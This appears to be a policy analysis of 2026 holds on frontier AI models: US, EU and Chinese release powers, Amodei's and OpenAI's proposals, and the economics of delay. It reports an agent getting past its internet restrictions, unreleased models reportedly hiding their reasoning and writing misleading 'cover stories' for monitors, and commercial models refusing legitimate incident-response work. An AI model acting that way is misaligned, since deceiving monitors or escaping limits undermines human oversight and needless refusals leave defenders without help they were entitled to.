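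Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot when they can no longer give the plaintiff a useful remedy. Legion could answer that the department reserved the right to restore the controls, and that courts would otherwise never review orders that last only a few weeks. No court appears to have decided whether access to a hosted model is an export, so the government could still rely on the same theory against another developer.

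Critics also call the government's actions prior restraint, which in American constitutional law means stopping speech before it occurs. Courts presume it to be unlawful. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that requiring a programmer to get an export licence before publishing encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

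A hosted model is a harder case than published code. Fable's answers contain information that people have an interest in receiving, but the government can argue that it is regulating a tool for finding and exploiting flaws, regardless of the ideas the tool expresses. Even when the Supreme Court has allowed officials to license films before they are shown, it has required a prompt decision, quick access to a judge, and that the censor bear the burden of proof. If these requirements apply to the Fable order, it would not meet them.

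thezvi uses "prior restraint" more loosely, for any system in which a developer needs permission to release a model. He thinks such a system could be good, and perhaps already necessary, if it covers only the leading developers' largest models and follows formal procedures that are hard to abuse. His objection is to unwritten decisions by the White House, which favour companies with connections, prevent everyone else from planning and invite corruption.

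### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

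Suppose Heron 2 is on sale in Europe, and an independent scientific panel warns that customers are using it to hack into hospitals. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, could evaluate Heron 2 and open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with its developer. If the developer offered to install a better filter, the Commission could make that offer legally binding and close the matter. Otherwise, it could request that the developer withdraw the model. The Commission would have to give its exact grounds and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it could skip the response period in an emergency. The developer could challenge a binding decision or a fine in the EU's courts.

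The European Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawing a model has no such condition of its own, so the Commission only has to consider withdrawal necessary and appropriate.

Article 93 doesn't make developers wait for approval before they release a model. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, fills part of this gap. Signatories promise to go ahead with development, release or use only if they have judged the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release.

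The code requires each signatory to follow criteria for acceptable risk that it largely sets itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### China's assessment before public launch

China requires more before a launch than the EU does. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators test a large model before they accept its registration. The measures don't cover research or internal use that involves no service to the Chinese public.

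The accompanying technical standard sets numerical thresholds, which the American and European powers lack. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must decline at least 95% of the test questions it should decline and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last requirement is a sensible check on overblocking, and a company can run all three tests itself before applying.

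Most of the listed risks concern content, including political material, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model like Heron 2 could meet all three percentages and still be very good at breaking into networks. The procedure's political purpose also makes it a poor model for a country that protects criticism of its government. Still, the agency had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, which shows that a regulator can demand evidence before a launch without stopping launches altogether.

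### What remains of the American state laws

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, and the final amendments removed the ban. From January 2027, developers will instead have to publish safety frameworks, register with a new state office and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they won't have to show anyone that a model is safe enough to release.

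California's 2025 law has no ban either. Large developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which would cover a model that never reaches customers. The attorney general can sue for fines but cannot order a developer to keep a model off the market. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, as a transparency law like the other two.

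The table compares the powers that governments have used or could use against a release:

| Measure | Notice to the developer | Stated standard | Deadline for the government | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order | Reportedly 90 minutes | Risk of military-intelligence use, with no capability threshold | None | No specific details in the letter | Narrow court challenge |
| GPT-5.6 request | Not disclosed | None published | None published | "Mythos-like" capability, from an unnamed source | None |
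| June executive order | Developer chooses to take part | Classified threshold | Up to 30 days of access | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | None |
| EU Article 93 | Normally ten working days to respond | "Necessary and appropriate" | None | Exact grounds | EU courts |
| China's review | Duty known before launch | Published content tests | 30 working days for the algorithm filing, none published for the model test | Required if the algorithm filing is incomplete | Administrative review or lawsuit |

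The Fable order scores worst, and it was the only American measure that forced a developer to do something. The Atlantic Council commentary proposes rules that would have changed this. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to committees of Congress within 48 hours. A suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

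The notification and the expiry date would put little burden on the government. Requiring ongoing harm before the government can act is more doubtful, because the first serious misuse of a model might be a catastrophe. A standard closer to aviation's would let officials act on strong evidence that a safeguard had failed and that the failure exposed a dangerous ability that weaker models could not already provide.

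### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

On the day of the Fable order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Government agencies or licensed private evaluators would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and the law would have to protect developers from favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

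On 30 November, he asked Congress for further measures. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes his plan for risk assessments before each training run and internal use, as well as before a sale. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, and a waiting period would delay the use of new models in AI research. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, regulators could also block the training or deployment of a model that crosses a capability threshold if safety and security have not improved to match.

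Amodei argues that a law is needed because voluntary promises fail if even one company abandons them. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. Otherwise, a developer could treat a regulator's approval as a defence against claims from anyone its model injured.

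President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. Amodei would respond to that risk by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, so that American developers can go more slowly without China catching up. His proposal therefore depends partly on another policy, which may not work. The controls would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests by holding back its Chinese competitors.

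Other opponents worry about how officials would use the power. A commentator from the Abundance Institute, quoted by thezvi, warned that requiring approval before release would slow deployment, raise barriers for new companies and concentrate power in regulators. The events of June support part of this objection, because officials chose which organisations could use GPT-5.6 and any company left off the list had nowhere to appeal. But the officials acted without a law, which also supports Amodei's case for a law that limits what they can do.

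An approval system also needs a competent evaluator. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which already tests models under voluntary agreements. The Atlantic Council commentary says CAISI is underfunded and lacks a confirmed director. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a weaker proposal, in which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. This rule would restrain developers only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. If the law instead made developers wait for CAISI to finish, a staff shortage would delay every release for an unknown time.

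Developers may be less honest in testing if the results can be used to block a release. They now share models with CAISI partly because doing so has no bad consequences for them, and the Atlantic Council commentary warns that they may stop volunteering information if it can trigger enforcement. Mandatory testing solves only part of this problem, because a company knows its model's weak points better than an evaluator who arrives a month before release. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to narrow that gap in knowledge.

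Blocking a training run is harder to justify than blocking a release, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A regulator would have to predict Heron 3's abilities from its planned computing power, smaller trial runs or Heron 2. If the regulator overestimated them, the developer would lose months over a danger that never appeared. A regulator that waited until it was certain might find that the company was already using the model internally. A rule that let training continue in steps, with tests at agreed checkpoints, would rely less on prediction, but it would interrupt runs that are expensive to stop.

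### OpenAI's shared thresholds

Hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

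The first threshold at which developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate would concern monitorability, or whether people can still reliably follow what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity, its proposed measure of capability, even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

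Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale, which a regulator would need when deciding whether to allow a training run. The two plans differ mainly in who enforces the thresholds. Amodei would have them enforced by law, while OpenAI's standards would rest on agreement among developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's essay leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The essay's perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

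Developers could agree on shared thresholds faster than Congress could pass a law, and an agreement might include companies in countries that American law doesn't reach. But an agreement may not last if nobody verifies the thresholds, because a cautious company wouldn't know whether its rivals were following them. OpenAI complained of a similar doubt when it paused work on its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. An agreement among competitors to limit their products could also lead to an antitrust case unless the government approved it.

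Amodei's plan needs votes in Congress. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections and public concern about AI made safety legislation more likely. The export restrictions Amodei supports were closest to a vote, as lawmakers were negotiating to add them to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of 2026.

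## Ending a hold, and what delay costs

The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 had no expiry date, so Anthropic had to negotiate an end to it. A developer that holds back its own model must decide for itself when it has done enough to release it.

### Five ways a hold can end

Suppose Heron 2's safety officer stops its launch because too many break-in requests get past the filter. The hold could end in any of these ways:

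- The engineers meet the conditions for release, for instance by building a filter that blocks 99 of every 100 break-in requests in a fixed test. The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service in this way.
- Time runs out. The company announces a six-week hold and launches Heron 2 when the six weeks are over, however good the filter is by then.
- The company sells a narrower version that can't work on network software at all.
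- A newer model replaces Heron 2, so nobody needs to decide about the old one.
- The company refuses the release for good.

An expiry date can restrain a government that suspends someone else's model, but it is a poor way to end a developer's own hold, because waiting does not fix the problem that led to it.

A hold can also end without anyone showing that the original model is safe. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and released Fable 5 in June 2026 instead, so it never had to show that the earlier model was fit for general release. OpenAI may replace GPT-6.1 Astra in the same way. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

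A developer should write down the conditions for ending a hold when the hold begins, because its managers will find it harder to be strict later, when each week of delay visibly loses sales and the danger is still hypothetical. If the filter still blocks only 97 requests in 100 after two months, someone will suggest that 97 was always good enough. The company can still accept 97 if the condition is written down, but someone has to record the change and defend it. Engineers can also use the written condition to decide what to work on.

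Sometimes a developer knows too little at the start of a hold to set conditions for ending it. The FAA was in this position when it grounded the 737 MAX. In such a case, Heron 2's safety officer could set a date for writing the conditions.

### The developers' holds of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two major holds between August and November 2026:

| Hold | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | What outsiders could check |
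|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs, tests, other research and customer products | Tested safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
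| OpenAI, September | An agent got past its internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work on models outside the pause, such as GPT-6.1 Astra | Confidence in additional safeguards | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic, general releases | Misuse classifiers too weak for more capable models | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Better classifiers | Which models went on sale, but not the standard for the classifiers |
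| Anthropic, pretraining | A decision to require better security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model, from November to at least January | Smaller-scale internal research | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | A disclosure in its share prospectus, but not the original start date |

On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the release delay. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the wider training pause.

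Help Net Security reported that OpenAI wanted tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment before restarting its largest run. In September, OpenAI said it had restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A company can install better safeguards, such as monitoring, without learning whether its model is aligned.

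OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making these changes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts' estimate that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the hack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The cost of idle researchers and later launches could be much larger, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

The September pause also covered testing and the use of tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Confidence is a weak condition, because two managers with the same test results may not be equally confident.

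In August, four days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late November, Anthropic had imposed two holds. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company paused general releases because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei didn't publish the standard or the classifiers' results.

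The pretraining delay began before Anthropic announced it in Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches found it among the risk factors in the prospectus of 26 October, where Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Starting a hold before a break-in is better than starting one afterwards, but it leaves outsiders with no incident against which to judge the repair.

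Anthropic described how it was using the time. Nolan reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had fixed over 18,000 security issues, was replacing some outside software with its own, and was reviewing its training data. These are measures of effort, and the number of repairs doesn't show how many serious flaws remain or whether a thief could still reach the weights.

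Anthropic could make the end of this hold easier to check than the beginning. It could give its embedded evaluators a list of conditions beforehand, and they could record the date pretraining starts and report whether the company had met those conditions. It wouldn't have to publish security details that would help thieves.

### Is one more week worth it?

Suppose Heron 2 is ready except for its filter, which engineers could improve with another week of work. The company estimates that launching today would carry a 2% chance of an attack that causes $5 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million (0.02 × $5 billion). The better filter would cut the chance by a fifth, to 1.6%, so waiting would avoid $20 million of expected harm. The delay would cost customers and the company $15 million in lost benefits, so waiting would have a net benefit of $5 million.

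Now suppose a rival sells a similar model, and attackers who couldn't use Heron 2 would use that one instead. If they would still cause half of the harm that waiting was meant to prevent, waiting is worth only $10 million, and releasing is better by $5 million. The two choices are equal if they would still cause a quarter of that harm.

Other changes to the estimates can also reverse the answer:

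| Assumption | Expected harm avoided by waiting a week | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | $20 million | Wait |
| Rivals cause half of the avoided harm | $10 million | Release |
| Rivals cause half, but the attack would cost $10 billion | $20 million | Wait |
| The chance of an attack is 1% | $10 million | Release |
| A second week cuts the remaining chance by another fifth | $16 million | Wait |
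| A third week does the same | $12.8 million | Release |

The last two rows show why a hold can be worth keeping for two weeks but not for a third. Each week of work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, so the reduction gets smaller every week while the loss from delay stays the same.

Nobody can measure the chance of an attack that has never happened, so a manager who wants to launch could estimate it at 1% as easily as 2%. The company should therefore write down its estimates before it works out which choice they lead to, and publish the range of estimates that would lead to the same choice.

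The calculation also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Hospitals would suffer most of the harm, while the company would lose much of the $15 million. If the company expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, waiting would save it just $2 million, so it might launch even though waiting would be better overall. Some losses, including deaths, can't be expressed well in money. In an average, a 2% chance of losing $5 billion also counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million, although a hospital system could recover from the $100 million loss far more easily.

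The calculation leaves out one consideration that favours waiting and another that favours release. Some of the benefit may be delayed by a week rather than lost, in which case waiting costs less than $15 million. But hospitals could be using Heron 2 to repair their networks during that week, and waiting could allow an attack that those repairs would have prevented. The calculation also assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, though the rival may respond by hurrying its own launch or by waiting too.

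### Commey's model of who is delayed

Commey's 2026 paper on withholding open weights distinguishes among the people a restriction delays. It assumes that a laboratory already has a model that could help both attackers and defenders. The laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them at once with safeguards, or publish them with almost no safeguards.

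Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute for a withheld model by stealing weights, imitating a hosted model or using a foreign one. Defenders can too, but they often have less money and fewer ways to get a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait until a model is easy to obtain.

Each of the first two groups finds a substitute at a random time. If a group's rate is λ a year, its chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute.

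Immediate publication would raise both figures to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. This illustrates Commey's central result that, if the model is equally useful to both groups, publication adds more to whichever group is slower to find a substitute. That group could also be the attackers. If they found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, publication would add about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

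The result doesn't mean a laboratory should publish. Publication would take opportunistic attackers from almost no access to full access, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey includes these drawbacks, along with the benefits of wider access, when comparing the four policies.

A head start for defenders works only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders take 0.4 years on average and attackers find substitutes at the illustrative rate, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer head start would hardly help. To know whether a programme like Project Glasswing gave defenders useful time, a developer has to measure how fast its partners install repairs.

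Commey then ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was the best option in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes. It was the best option in 38.2% of the quarter of combinations where opportunistic misuse was most severe, compared with 2.5% of the quarter where it was least severe.

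Commey acknowledges that these percentages depend on the choice of assumptions, so they aren't the chances that each policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access ranked first 32.3% of the time, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33.4%. With a narrower range, it ranked first only 7.7% of the time. None of the rates comes from measurements of real attackers or defenders.

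Several of the model's simplifications favour particular policies. Commey always assumes that published weights bring larger everyday benefits than controlled access, and varies only how much larger. The model leaves out leaks from the defenders selected for a head start, although outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. It also excludes shocks that affect everyone, such as a foreign developer publishing equivalent weights, which would give both groups a substitute at once. At its fixed discount rate of 35% a year, a harm two years away counts about half as much as one today.

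Commey's most important omission for the 2026 holds is a separate term for harm that the laboratory's own model causes without an attacker. The analysis is useful for deciding who should get a tool that people might misuse, but it is little help in deciding whether to keep training or using a model that exceeds its instructions.

### Rivals and defenders

Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Commey cites figures from Britain's AI Security Institute that suggest followers are also getting closer. In July 2026, leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in tests the previous year. The newer comparisons cover only a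 few simulated networks, so they are weaker evidence than the institute's tests of narrower skills.

A report described by Fudan University concludes that a laboratory that pauses alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. It proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, provided each can verify what the others do. A joint pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but no such verification system exists yet, and a developer with a dangerous model can't wait for one.

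Amodei argues instead that a cautious company can lead others to adopt its practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the field. thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in, and argues that a company could set an example from second place. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators, but matching a six-week delay would be a bigger sacrifice, so this precedent only modestly supports Amodei's argument.

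The competition objection is strongest when the withheld model would mainly help outsiders do something they can already do with a rival's model, and much weaker when the model itself is faulty. For example, if Heron 2 deletes patients' records, a rival's launch doesn't make Heron 2 safer to sell.

Delays also hurt defenders, who, like patients during the drug lag, may never learn what they lost. Hugging Face's staff did learn, when they used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events after the July break-in. Commey recounts that they first tried commercial models, which refused requests containing real attack code, apparently because the safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

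This case is better evidence against clumsy safeguards than against holds, because the models that declined were already on sale. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, which would be limited to one case and fully logged. The alternative Commey offers is a vetted model that critical organisations keep on their own machines. Either would help defenders without a general release.

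### Is withholding a form of publicity?

Tech Trenches argues that warnings about dangerous AI keep arriving close to launches and fundraising. In 2019, OpenAI, where Amodei led research, called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. In June 2026, an Anthropic co-founder published an essay on AI that builds itself, three days after the company confidentially filed for its stock listing. The essay on the six-week delay came 11 days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches acknowledges that it can't prove anyone timed these statements. These companies launch products and raise money so often that almost anything they publish would fall close to such an event.

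The 7% rise in Anthropic's share price that morning is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

Companies' private requests are better evidence. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic's policy staff soon said they would change that part, and Amodei's November essay asked for much stronger federal powers. Readers have reason to wait for the text of a bill before they trust the essay.

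A company may also restrict access for profit. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription income and data about how customers use the model, whether or not it delays attackers. A company that publishes weights can also have selfish reasons, such as undercutting a competitor while other people are harmed by the misuse.

None of this settles whether a particular model is dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute independently confirmed that Mythos Preview could complete long simulated attacks, so the evidence of that danger didn't come only from Anthropic. OpenAI published no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra. The publicity objection is therefore stronger against an unexplained hold than against one with outside tests and a stated condition, even when both bring the company favourable headlines.

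### Models that stay inside the company

When a developer holds back its most capable model from general release, its own staff may still use it every day. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their unreleased models. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said these models were far more powerful than the ones on sale and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

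The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. They also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

Two dozen sources show that the debate is real, but not how many of the companies' thousands of employees share these fears. The most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a journalist. The sources are all anonymous, and the report contains no test results that an outsider could check.

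In their published replies, neither company disputed the concern. An OpenAI spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may hold back even at a cost. Both companies expressed an intention to be careful, but neither said in its reply what it would do if its researchers couldn't find a way to control the next model.

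The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point about internal use. OpenAI's investigation, as Commey summarises it, traced the attack mainly to a research model that existed only inside the company and was running with reduced safeguards. Withholding that model from customers wouldn't have prevented the attack.

Internal use also makes it harder to judge when a hold should end. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is right, a clean record during months of staff use is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and making it the main condition for general release would be risky.

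Business Today, summarising the same report, describes a compromise in which outsiders would get specialised products for business, science or mathematics without the full capabilities of the underlying model. Anthropic and OpenAI have already shared some results this way. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Readers can check a proof without access to the model that produced it.

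The arrangement would suit mathematics better than cybersecurity, where a result may itself be a working attack. Only the developer would have full use of the model, and its staff would have to run it constantly to supply the products. If Heron 2 were under such an arrangement, the safety officer would need separate conditions for selling its results and for letting staff run it, and the power to stop both.
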